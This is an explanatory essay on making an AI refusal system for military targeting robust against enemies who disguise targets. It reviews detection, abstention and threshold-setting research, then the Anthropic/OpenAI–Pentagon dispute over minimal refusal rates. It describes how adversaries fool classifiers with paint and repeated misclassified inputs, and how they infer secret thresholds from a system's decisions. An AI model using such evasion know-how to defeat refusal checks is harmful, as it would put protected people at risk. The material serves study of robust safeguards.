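### Detecting tampering instead

A system could try to detect that someone has altered an image and pass it to a human, without working out the correct label. Detection sounds much easier than correct classification. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies this kind of detection for patches, including for some images that the network misclassifies even without a patch.

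Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is at most a factor of two in the budget, if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose a detector either labels an image correctly or rejects it whenever the enemy has moved the image by at most ε, and never rejects the original. A classifier can then correct any change of up to ε/2:

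- If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses its label.
- If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is among them.
- Whatever image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct.

A detector that withstands changes of ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2, and vice versa. The conversion requires a search that is far too slow for practical use, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists. The proof is mainly useful for identifying implausible claims. On CIFAR-10, for example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% against changes of 4/255, but the best known figure was about 79%.

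Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that, if the claims made for 12 of them were true, it would be possible to build classifiers far harder to fool than any that existed. Many of the detectors failed completely in later tests. A military buyer should therefore be suspicious of a supplier who admits that its classifier is easy to fool but promises to detect every attempt.

### Scoring what the enemy cannot change

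A developer can also compute the score only from features that the enemy can't alter, rather than limit how far the enemy can move it. Changes to the other features then don't affect the score, so the guarantee is exact and needs no allowance for them. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses this method to detect attacks on computer networks.

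Leaving paint and markings out of the score loses information. Suppose the average scores of lawful and unlawful orders are then only 2 apart instead of 3. Keeping missed refusals at 8.8% requires a threshold of 0.645, which gives 25.9% false refusals. Protecting the original score against a change of 1 gives the same false refusal rate, but with the new score, repainting lawful trucks can no longer raise that rate to 63.9%.

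Features that are hard to fake are more difficult to find on a battlefield than in a computer network. A vehicle's route, weight and engine heat are harder to fake than its colour, but the enemy can drive a fuel truck to a hospital before its real destination or imitate the heat of another engine. The law requires attackers to respect the red cross, but anyone with paint can add or cover one.

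## Guarantees against an enemy with no limits

Robust thresholds fail once the enemy exceeds the perturbation budget, and soldiers can easily exceed it with paint. Other research sets no limit on the inputs an enemy may present. It lets the system abstain and uses the inputs encountered in the field to decide which ones to abstain on. This research consists of mathematical proofs and one experiment on handwritten letters, and none of it concerns a military system.

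In this theory, the system can call an order lawful or unlawful, or abstain. Mistakes include both missed refusals, where it calls an unlawful order lawful, and false refusals, where it calls a lawful order unlawful. When it abstains, it withholds the attack, so abstaining on a lawful order has the same effect as a false refusal if no human takes over.

### Repeating a single error

Like the enemy with the white-covered trucks described earlier, anyone who finds one input that the system gets wrong can present it repeatedly. If the enemy presents nothing else, the system is wrong every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that this defeats any rule for answering and abstaining that the developer fixes in advance, unless the rule abstains on everything or never errs.

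One solution is to examine the unlabelled field inputs as a group before deciding which ones to abstain on. For example, 3,000 pictures of trucks with white canvas covers in one week would be suspicious, even though a single one would not.

They also give a reason to drop the usual limit on tampering. They cite Yuan and colleagues (2019), who studied spammers evading detectors of explicit images. The spammers made conspicuous changes, such as putting a large coloured rectangle over the picture, rather than changes too small to see.

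### How Rejectron decides where to abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues call their setting PQ learning. The learner receives labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from Q, the distribution met in the field. It has to keep both its rate of mistakes on Q and its rate of abstentions on P low.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. It trains a rule h that labels every labelled example correctly.
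2. It searches for another rule c that also labels all of them correctly but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the field inputs.
3. The system abstains wherever c and h disagree.
4. The algorithm repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such rule.

Suppose none of the labelled trucks had a white cover, but white-covered trucks make up a fifth of the field images. The classifier h calls them lawful targets, but a rule that calls them protected would fit the labelled data equally well. The system can't tell from that data which rule is right, so it abstains on white-covered trucks.

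The limit on mistakes follows from the search's stopping condition. The true rule is one of the candidates, so the search would not have stopped if h still differed from it on more than a share ε of the remaining field inputs.

The limit on abstentions depends on how flexible the rules are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in a class can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff can refuse the lower-scoring of two orders and accept the higher-scoring one. Linear rules on p features have a VC dimension of p + 1.

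Each round of the search removes more than a share ε of the field inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The region where the system abstains is therefore built from a limited number of rules of limited flexibility, and it contains none of the labelled examples. Such a region is unlikely to contain many other inputs from the same source as those examples.

With n labelled examples, n field inputs, VC dimension d and confidence 1 − δ, both rates are at most

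ε* = √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and 90% confidence, the limit on both mistakes and abstentions is 16.9%. Lowering both limits to 5% takes about 145,000 labelled examples and as many field inputs. With the original 10,000 examples, the developer can instead limit mistakes to 5% by raising the limit on abstentions to 57%.

These limits hold even if the enemy knows the labelled examples, the rule h and the algorithm, and chooses the field inputs afterwards. They also hold if the enemy adds correctly labelled examples to the training data.

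With this protection, the error shrinks more slowly as data is added. It shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), compared with roughly d/n when there is no enemy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do better.

The algorithm is also hard to run, because Step 2 requires finding the best rule in the class. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) notes that this is intractable even for linear rules. The paper gives faster algorithms for training inputs that follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, but battlefield images do not.

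### The experiment on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on images of eight lowercase letters. The attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. Half of the test set was these copies and half was ordinary letters.

The simplified version trains a classifier to tell field inputs from labelled ones, as is done to estimate covariate-shift weights, and abstains on inputs that the classifier clearly identifies as field inputs. With a suitable cutoff, it made few mistakes on the attacked set and rarely abstained on ordinary letters.

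For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, then a leading method for training a network to abstain, which never sees the field inputs.

| Test set | SelectiveNet abstained | Wrong among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lowercase letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Half lowercase, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Half ordinary, half repeated errors | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet handled the capitals well by abstaining on most of them, but it barely reacted to the repeated errors. It clearly failed, although the 76.78% error rate can't be right for the test set described, since even a system that got every copy wrong would have had an error rate of about 48% among its answers. The attack was also easy to spot, because the 24,000 copies came from only eight images.

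### Why the limit covers only ordinary inputs

Rejectron limits how often the system abstains on inputs like the labelled examples. No useful algorithm could also limit abstentions on the inputs the system receives in the field, because the enemy might show it only vehicles unlike anything in the labelled data. The system would then have no basis for an answer and should abstain on all of them.

The abstention rate in the field can exceed the ordinary rate by as much as the total variation distance between the two input distributions. Suppose the system abstains on at most 5% of ordinary inputs, and the enemy replaces 40% of the inputs with its own. The system may then abstain on up to 45% of all inputs. Inputs that the enemy left alone account for at most 5 of those 45 percentage points.

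Where the distributions overlap, capping the weights gives a tighter limit, as it did for error rates. Inputs at most five times as common in the field as in the labelled data can add at most 25 points.

### A price for every abstention

A commander may care about every abstention, whoever made the input. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake and a fixed loss α to each abstention, including abstentions on inputs from the enemy.

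The method considers every rule that fits the labelled data. For each possible choice of abstentions, it calculates the greatest loss the system could incur if any one of those rules were true, then picks the choice for which that loss is smallest. The calculation uses only known quantities, so the guarantee is as good as if the developer knew which inputs the enemy had altered and abstained on exactly those.

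With confidence 1 − δ, the average cost per input is at most

α × (share of inputs altered) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

Suppose an abstention counts a tenth as much as a mistake and the enemy alters 20% of the inputs. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and 90% confidence, the loss is at most 2% + 2.9%, or 4.9%. A system that abstained on everything would have a loss of 10%. If the enemy altered 90% of the inputs, the limit would be 11.9%, which is higher than the loss from never acting.

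The second term shrinks in proportion to d/n, as it would without an enemy. PQ learning cannot match this rate because it has to do well on two populations at once, the one the labelled examples come from and the one met in the field. When a kind of input is rare in the first but common in the second, the learner risks abstaining too often on the first or making too many mistakes on the second. When each abstention instead carries a fixed penalty, only the field inputs count.

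A fixed penalty per abstention also counts the thousandth abstention as no more harmful than the first. That is wrong if each abstention goes to a human reviewer, because abstaining is far more harmful per case when reviewers cannot clear the queue than when the queue is short.

### Enemy inputs in an ordinary stream

Rejectron needs a batch of field inputs before it can choose where to abstain, but a drone meets its targets one at a time. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced a model for this situation. In each of T rounds:

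1. The enemy decides whether to insert an input of its choice. If it does not, the system receives an ordinary input, drawn at random from a fixed distribution.
2. The system answers "lawful" or "unlawful", or abstains.
3. The system learns the right answer, but not whether the enemy made the input.

Mistakes count against the system in every round, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs, where they are called false abstentions. The enemy may insert any number of inputs.

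In the simplest case, each order has a single score, and one cutoff always separates lawful orders from unlawful ones. The system tracks the highest score known to be lawful and the lowest known to be unlawful, and abstains between them, so it never makes a mistake. Correctly labelled inputs from the enemy can only narrow the gap. An ordinary order falls into the gap only if it sets a new record among the ordinary orders so far, as the highest-scoring lawful one or the lowest-scoring unlawful one. For the n-th ordinary order, the chance of that is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to fewer than 20 false abstentions on average.

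With more flexible rules, a system that requires certainty may abstain on almost everything. To abstain less, it has to risk some mistakes and learn from them.

### If the system knows the ordinary distribution

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for a system that knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. The method measures how much uncertainty remains among the rules that still fit the data. For each k up to d, it takes the probability that those rules could label k fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way and multiplies it by βᵏ, where β is chosen by the developer. The sum of these products is the measure of uncertainty.

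For each new input, the system calculates what this total would become under either answer. If both values exceed three quarters of the current total, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value. A mistake then leaves the smaller value, so each mistake cuts the total by at least a quarter. The total starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to

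d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

An ordinary input causes an abstention with probability at most 2/β, because few ordinary inputs can leave both values large.

With T = 10,000, d = 10 and β = 10,000, the system makes at most 320 mistakes, and its expected number of false abstentions is at most two. Raising β to 100,000 raises the limit on mistakes to 400 but lowers the limit on expected false abstentions to 0.2. These limits hold even if the enemy reacts to everything the system does.

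Knowing the distribution is a very strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that estimating the probabilities used in the 2023 method directly from samples would require a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. If the exponent is d itself, T = 10,000 and d = 10 would require on the order of 10⁴⁰ samples.

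### If it does not know the distribution

In February 2026, Edelman and Goel proved that this knowledge matters. Without it, for at least one class with a VC dimension of 1, every method makes on the order of √T mistakes and false abstentions combined.

The proof uses a sequence in which ordinary inputs are mixed with the enemy's. For T = 10,000, the sequence has 100 blocks of 100 cases. Each block draws on 100 kinds of vehicle, exactly one of which is protected. One randomly chosen block is ordinary traffic, and the enemy inserted the other 99. The blocks look alike, so each abstention has a one in 100 chance of falling on an ordinary input. Until the protected kind appears in a block, calling a vehicle unprotected has about a one in 100 chance of being a mistake. Either choice therefore adds about 0.01 per case to the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs plus mistakes, for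 a total on the order of 100.

Yu and Blanchard (2026) extended this to a trade-off in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. For any a between 0 and 1, some enemy can force either Tᵃ/32 mistakes or T¹⁻ᵃ/2 false abstentions. They also gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension, but it fell well short of that limit.

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap for enemies who plan all their inputs in advance. Their method makes about Tᵃ mistakes and d × T¹⁻ᵃ false abstentions, up to constant factors, and they proved that no method can do better for some classes. Over 10,000 cases, a developer could aim for roughly 100 mistakes and 100d false abstentions, or 10 mistakes and 1,000d false abstentions. With d = 10, the second guarantee is empty because it allows the system to abstain on every ordinary case.

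The method works because ordinary cases remain exchangeable among themselves. In any history of cases, the system would abstain on only about 2d/β of them if each had come last, where β is again a setting the developer chooses. The latest ordinary case is equally likely to be any of the ordinary ones so far, so the chance that the system abstains on the i-th ordinary case is at most about 2d/(βi), whatever the enemy has inserted.

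The constants matter at this scale. Blanchard and colleagues give them in full for a simpler version of the method, shown in the last row of the table. All rows are for 10,000 cases, with d = 1 in the first row and d = 10 in the rest.

| What the system knows | Enemy may react | Mistakes | Expected false abstentions | Constants included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, and that some cutoff is never wrong | Yes | 0 | Under 20 | Yes |
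| The ordinary distribution | Yes | 320 | 2 | Yes |
| Only the class of rules, balanced | No | 100 | 1,000 | No |
| Only the class of rules, few mistakes | No | 10 | 10,000 | No |
| Only the class of rules, simpler method with β = 0.01 | No | 334 | 5,300 | Yes |

The proof that no method can do better is also weak at this scale. With d = 10 and at most 100 expected false abstentions, it shows only that some enemy can force about one mistake. "Tight" refers to how the numbers grow with T and d. Over a million cases, the balanced option would make about 1,000 mistakes, a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. By contrast, the online threshold updates described earlier hold the error rate near a fixed target rather than pushing it towards zero.

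When the enemy reacts to the system, the method for an unknown distribution covers only classes with additional structure. Linear rules are one such class, but with ten features the limit on false abstentions contains a factor of 10⁵ × (log T)⁵, far more than 10,000 cases.

### How well the assumptions fit combat

All of these guarantees assume that the same input always has the same right answer. That assumption fails when the enemy puts prisoners in ordinary trucks, which can look the same with or without them. In the running example, the scores overlap, so the never-wrong cutoff in the first row of the table does not exist. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in PQ learning, if the best rule in the class is wrong in up to 2% of cases, no method can guarantee that both mistakes and abstentions stay below 5%. They also state that their model does not cover cases where the right answer for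 an input changes between training and use, so new rules of engagement would void the guarantee.

The true rule must also belong to a class of rules with known, limited flexibility. A neural network with a million adjustable weights can have a VC dimension of a million or more. At that size, bringing Rejectron's limit down to 5% would take nearly 30 billion labelled orders. A developer can freeze the network and learn only a cutoff on its score, which reduces the VC dimension to 1 but doesn't correct errors in the score.

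The proofs require correct labels, because the methods discard any rule that contradicts a label they rely on. A single false label, such as one based on the staged evidence described earlier, can therefore eliminate the true rule.

Verdicts may not arrive at all. Blanchard and colleagues have a version in which the system learns the right answer only when it doesn't abstain. This adds a term of order d × (ln 2T)³ to the number of false abstentions, which is already about 9,700 for d = 10 and T = 10,000. Even this version assumes a verdict on every order the system calls unlawful, although no strike took place that could test that judgment.

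The limit applies to the total number of mistakes and does not distinguish between kinds. At 1,000 targets a day, 10,000 cases take ten days and normally include ten unlawful orders. With a threshold of 1.645, the system in the running example makes about 500 mistakes in that time, of which about one is a missed refusal. A limit of 320 mistakes is lower, but it would allow the system to miss all ten unlawful orders, plus another 310 that the enemy had arranged. The limit is more useful over longer periods because it grows slowly. It is about 445 for a year of 365,000 cases, whereas an enemy who repeats one error against a fixed threshold can cause any number of mistakes.

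Kalai and Kanade's method lets a developer penalize missed refusals far more heavily than wrongful ones. Even then, the 2.9% in the earlier example would permit up to 289 missed refusals in 10,000 cases.

The lower bounds show that some classes of rules are hard, but the hard cases are artificial. In Edelman and Goel's proof, the enemy supplies 99% of the inputs when T is 10,000. A real refusal system might do much better than these bounds imply, as the example with a single score shows.

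### When abstaining is what the enemy wants

The stream model does not penalize abstaining on an input made by the enemy. That makes sense for the example Blanchard and colleagues use, a processor that saves time by predicting the next step of a program. If it makes no prediction on an attacker's input, it runs at normal speed, and its owner has no interest in speeding up the attacker's work.

In combat, whether the system should abstain depends on what the enemy has done. It should hold fire if soldiers stage a worthless decoy or make civilians look like fighters. But if they paint a red cross on a fuel truck, they want the system to abstain. Suppose the enemy disguises 3,000 lawful targets over ten days and the system abstains on all of them. Under the model, none of these abstentions counts as a mistake or a false abstention, even though the system failed to attack 3,000 targets that the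 commander could lawfully strike.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not penalize abstaining on the enemy's inputs, and they suggest adding a penalty as an extension. But a penalty would destroy most of the guarantees. If orders are judged by a single score, the enemy could always present one in the middle of the gap between known lawful and known unlawful scores. Either answer might be wrong, and abstaining would also be penalized. Learning the order's label narrows the gap, but the enemy can then present an order in the new middle. If the computer stores scores with limited precision, this ends after a few dozen rounds, but images and reports give the enemy far more inputs to choose from. Yu and Blanchard call abstention without penalty "essentially necessary" for a meaningful guarantee when much of the data may come from the enemy.

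Kalai and Kanade do penalize these abstentions, but their upper bound on the loss rises with the share of inputs the enemy alters. The commander sets the penalty for each abstention, but the enemy can cause more of them by altering more inputs.

A commander could not check the guarantee on false abstentions in the field. The unit can count mistakes once correct verdicts arrive, but to count false abstentions it would have to know which of the inputs it declined to judge came from the enemy, and in this model that information is never available.

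## Choosing a threshold against an enemy who adapts

Lowering the refusal threshold protects against an enemy who causes missed refusals, but it helps one who causes false refusals. Game theory offers a way to choose a threshold when the enemy can cause either error. The operator assumes that the enemy knows the threshold and will respond in the most harmful way possible, then picks the threshold that minimizes that harm. This research comes from statistics and computer security, so the military figures still come from the invented example.

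### The worst-case threshold

In the running example, lawful orders score 0 on average and unlawful orders 3. Suppose the enemy can move any score by up to m. At a threshold t:

- worst false refusal rate = 1 − Φ(t − m)
- worst missed refusal rate = Φ(t + m − 3)

Raising t lowers the first rate and raises the second. If both rates matter equally, the enemy will raise whichever it can make larger, so the operator does best where the two are equal. Because 1 − Φ(z) = Φ(−z), they are equal when m − t = t + m − 3, which gives t = 1.5. The m cancels, so the operator doesn't need to know how far the enemy can move the scores to choose t.

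Both worst-case rates are then Φ(m − 1.5). They are 6.7% with no tampering, 30.9% if the enemy can move scores by 1, and 50% if it can move them by 1.5. At the earlier threshold of 1.645, an enemy who could move scores by 1 would have chosen to cause more missed refusals, raising their rate to 36.1%.

At m = 1.5, the enemy can give lawful and unlawful orders the same distribution of scores, so the score is useless for telling them apart. At m = 2, the worst-case error rates rise to 69.1%, and the operator would do better to refuse half of all orders at random.

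In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) studied an enemy who tries to cause both kinds of error at once. They proved that if the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread and equal weight, no classifier can beat a cutoff at the midpoint between them, so a larger neural network working from the same inputs would not help.

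### When the errors have different costs

Giving the two rates equal weight treats a missed refusal as much worse than a false refusal when unlawful orders are rare. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, there are 999 lawful orders for each unlawful one, so one missed refusal counts as much as 999 false refusals.

Let C be the number of false refusals that are as bad as one missed refusal. In the running example, the result of Dobriban and colleagues gives this threshold for the lowest total cost:

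t = 1.5 + ln(999/C) / (3 − 2m)

| False refusals as bad as one missed refusal (C) | Threshold, no tampering | Threshold, scores can move by 1 | Worst false refusal rate, scores can move by 1 | Worst missed refusal rate, scores can move by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 8.41 | about 0% | about 100% |
| 100 | 2.27 | 3.80 | 0.3% | 96.4% |
| 999 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | −0.80 | 96.4% | 0.3% |

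When the enemy tampers by 1, the threshold's distance from 1.5 triples. Two operators who set C at 100 and at 10,000 would choose thresholds 1.5 apart in peacetime conditions. Against this enemy their thresholds would be 4.6 apart, and one operator's AI would refuse almost nothing while the other's would refuse almost everything.

The threshold moves less if the enemy can raise only one error rate at a time. The operator then chooses the threshold that makes the two worst-case costs equal, instead of the one that minimizes their sum. When C is 10,000, that threshold is 0.51, and the worst-case rates are 68.6% for false refusals and 6.9% for missed refusals.

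### Random and secret thresholds

An operator could also pick the threshold at random for each order. This doesn't help against an enemy who can move every score by the full amount without any drawback, because that enemy moves them as far as possible wherever the threshold is.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows that mixing classifiers helps only if the enemy can fool each of them separately but not all with the same change. In one of its small examples, under attack, the best single linear classifier is wrong a third of the time and an equal mix of two is wrong a quarter of the time. Mixing two cutoffs on one score can't help in this way, because a disguise that lifts a truck's score over the higher cutoff also lifts it over the lower one.

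Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) had argued more generally for random classifiers in *Randomization matters*. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues qualify that argument by proving that, with two labels, for any random classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well, though it may have to be of a more complex type.

Randomizing the threshold can help when a better disguise has a drawback for the enemy. Suppose a lightly disguised fuel truck carries 10 tons and gets past a threshold of 1.5, while a heavy disguise gets past 2.5 but leaves room for 4 tons. Losing a truck is as bad for the enemy as losing 10 tons of fuel. Against a fixed threshold of 1.5, the enemy uses the light disguise. If the system instead uses 2.5 for a random 31% of orders, the light disguise is worth 3.8 tons on average (0.69 × 10 − 0.31 × 10), so the enemy switches to the heavy one and delivers 4 tons instead of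 10.

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, found this effect with performance curves from a real network-intrusion detector. Their simulated attacker knew the probability of each threshold and was penalized when caught. For one type of attack, the defender used the best threshold for routine traffic 54% of the time and stricter ones often enough that the attacker more than halved the strength of the attack. Over 34 other curves, randomizing reduced the defender's losses by 5% to 20%, or 15% on average, compared with the best fixed threshold.

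Randomising helps only when the attack is neither too easy nor too hard. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) tested equal mixes of two decision trees on three datasets. The mixes beat the best fixed classifier when gaming the system was moderately hard.

Varying the refusal threshold puts the people the system should protect at greater risk. In the fuel-truck example, using the higher threshold 31% of the time raises missed refusals from 6.7% to 14.2%, so the system attacks more than twice as many real ambulances. It could also attack one ambulance and spare an identical one, which a commander would find hard to justify to an investigator.

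Keeping the threshold secret offers limited protection. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from data, an attacker can efficiently learn the same rule from its decisions. An enemy who could read scores from a captured drone and watch which vehicles the system spares could halve the range of possible thresholds with each test. Ten tests would narrow a range of 3 to about 0.003.

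Switching randomly between two rules makes the system harder for the enemy to predict, but only on orders where the rules disagree. Cutoffs of 1.5 and 2.5 disagree on 6.1% of lawful orders, so if the system uses them equally often, the enemy's best guess is right for 97% of lawful orders. Vorobeychik and Li also found that randomizing helps against targeted attacks but usually not against indiscriminate ones.

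Secrecy can even increase the operator's own errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls this increase the "price of opacity" and gives conditions under which it occurs. In war, hospital staff who don't know which markings a system recognizes can't choose the ones that would protect them.

### What deferral gains and costs

Deferring doubtful orders to a human reduces outright errors under attack but stops more orders when there is no attack. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) defines ordinary error as the share of unaltered inputs that a system gets wrong or abstains on, and adversarial error as the share of altered inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining. The paper proves that widening the range of inputs on which the system abstains, however the developer chooses it, raises ordinary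 error and lowers adversarial error. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because an abstention counts as an error only on unaltered inputs.

*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives formulas for a system that abstains within a fixed distance of its decision boundary. The table applies them to the running example, assuming the enemy can move scores by 1. The last column adds the downside that neither definition includes.

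| Cutoffs | Ordinary error | Adversarial error | Lawful orders deferred or refused if the enemy raises their scores by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 only | 6.7% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| 0 and 3.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

If an adversarial error counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the best cutoffs are about −0.15 and 3.15, and the system gets wrong or defers 56% of orders even with no enemy present. A better model can improve these figures. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, Laidlaw and Feizi lowered both kinds of error by training the model to classify and abstain together.

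### The load on reviewers

Suppose a person reviews every refusal and each review takes ten minutes. With 1,000 lawful orders a day and a false refusal rate of 5%, reviewing the false refusals takes about 8 hours a day, or one reviewer's shift. If the enemy raises the scores of lawful orders by 1, the rate rises to 25.9% and the reviews take 43 hours.

Two reviewers could handle 96 cases a day in eight-hour shifts, so the backlog would grow by about 163 cases a day. After three days, the backlog would take them five days to clear. To keep up, they would have to spend less than four minutes on each case.

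False refusals can lead to missed ones if reviewers have to rush. At a threshold of 1.645, the system refuses 91.2% of unlawful orders. If hurried reviewers wrongly approve a fifth of these, the overall missed refusal rate rises from 8.8% to 27%, even though the enemy has disguised only lawful targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) warns that operators may defer too readily to AI recommendations that come with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets. It also cites a book that puts the peak output of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, at 5,000 targets in a day. At that pace, reviewing one day's false refusals would take 42 hours without deception and 216 hours with it.

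A unit that can't review every refusal has to choose which ones to review, and the enemy can exploit a predictable choice. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) describes a security team that investigates only alerts about high-value computers, which leaves moderately valuable ones open to attack. If reviewers looked only at refusals involving missile launchers, the enemy could safely disguise fuel trucks.

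Choosing some cases at random removes that certainty, but the best probabilities can be hard to find. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves that, in its model of sensors and attack routes, finding them is NP-hard when attackers know the probabilities. This means no known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) includes the cost of investigating alarms when choosing the threshold. In that model, the attacker knows the defender's plan and chooses when to attack, so the hours when reviewers are on duty would matter too.

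### What can follow a refusal

Review is only one possible response to a refusal. Each response requires something different from an enemy who wants to protect a lawful target.

| Response | What the enemy has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Deceive a person as well as the software, or cause more refusals than people can review | Takes minutes, and gets worse under load |
| Second sensor, with refusal only if both sensors agree | Disguise the target from both sensors | Hiding a protected sign from one sensor can cause an attack |
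| Holding fire | Disguise the target from one sensor | The enemy can reuse a disguise that works |

Suppose a thermal camera produces a second score with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. If the system refuses only when both scores reach 1.645, false refusals fall from 5% to 0.25%. Paint that perfectly fools the ordinary camera raises false refusals to only 4.6%, so an enemy who wants more must also imitate an ambulance's heat. But missed refusals rise from 8.8% to 16.8%, and an enemy who perfectly hides protected vehicles from one camera can raise missed refusals to 95%.

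If the system refuses when either score reaches the threshold, deception mainly causes false refusals instead of missed ones. Missed refusals fall to 0.8%, and reach only 8.4% if the enemy completely fools one camera. False refusals rise to 9.7%, and to 92% if paint fools one camera. The operator therefore still has to decide which error matters more. The benefit also depends on the two scores having independent errors, which they don't if the enemy uses a real ambulance to carry fuel.

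Holding fire needs no reviewers or extra equipment, but the harm it risks depends on the task. Laidlaw and Feizi give the example of a self-driving car that stops when it is unsure what it sees. A system attacking a parked truck can often wait in the same way, but one defending against an incoming missile can't.

### Which error matters more

The Pentagon's case for few refusals relies on such emergencies. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a military blog post, quotes an interview with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He says he asked Anthropic about a drone swarm approaching a base where 1,000 soldiers are asleep, and about a hypersonic missile that leaves two minutes to respond. He says the company's answer on the missile was to call and work it out, though he adds that Anthropic later denied this. He also argues that a company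 that sells the military a plane doesn't decide where it flies.

The Intercept reports that the disputed OpenAI document listed testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among the company's obligations. It defined these as national security models with minimal refusal rates, but did not describe which requests they should accept. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation and later said it was not the final version.

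OpenAI says it rejected the wording. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows use for "all lawful purposes" but says the company keeps full discretion over its safety systems and will not supply models with "guardrails off". The company also says it is still unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

The case for caution starts with the models' unreliability. According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Anthropic's leaders worried that the military might use models where they are unreliable or could endanger lives. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) describes emails released by a court in which chief executive Dario Amodei ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses".

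Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means few or no safeguards. But Khlaaf also objects to private companies making wartime decisions that are the state's responsibility, which is close to Michael's position on who should decide.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of examples. If a false refusal lets a missile kill 1,000 soldiers and a missed refusal lets the system shoot down an airliner with 200 people aboard, C is 0.2. If a false refusal only delays an attack on a truck until tomorrow and a missed refusal lets the system destroy a full ambulance, C could be in the thousands. With one unlawful order in 1,000 and no tampering, the threshold would be 4.3 for the missile defence and 0.73 for the truck attack at a C of 10,000. A single refusal rate for both tasks would be wrong for at least one.

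Agreeing on "all lawful purposes" doesn't set the threshold either. Both sides can agree that the system should carry out lawful orders and still disagree about an order that has a one in 650 chance of being unlawful. Carrying it out is right only if obeying an unlawful order is less than about 650 times as bad as refusing a lawful one.
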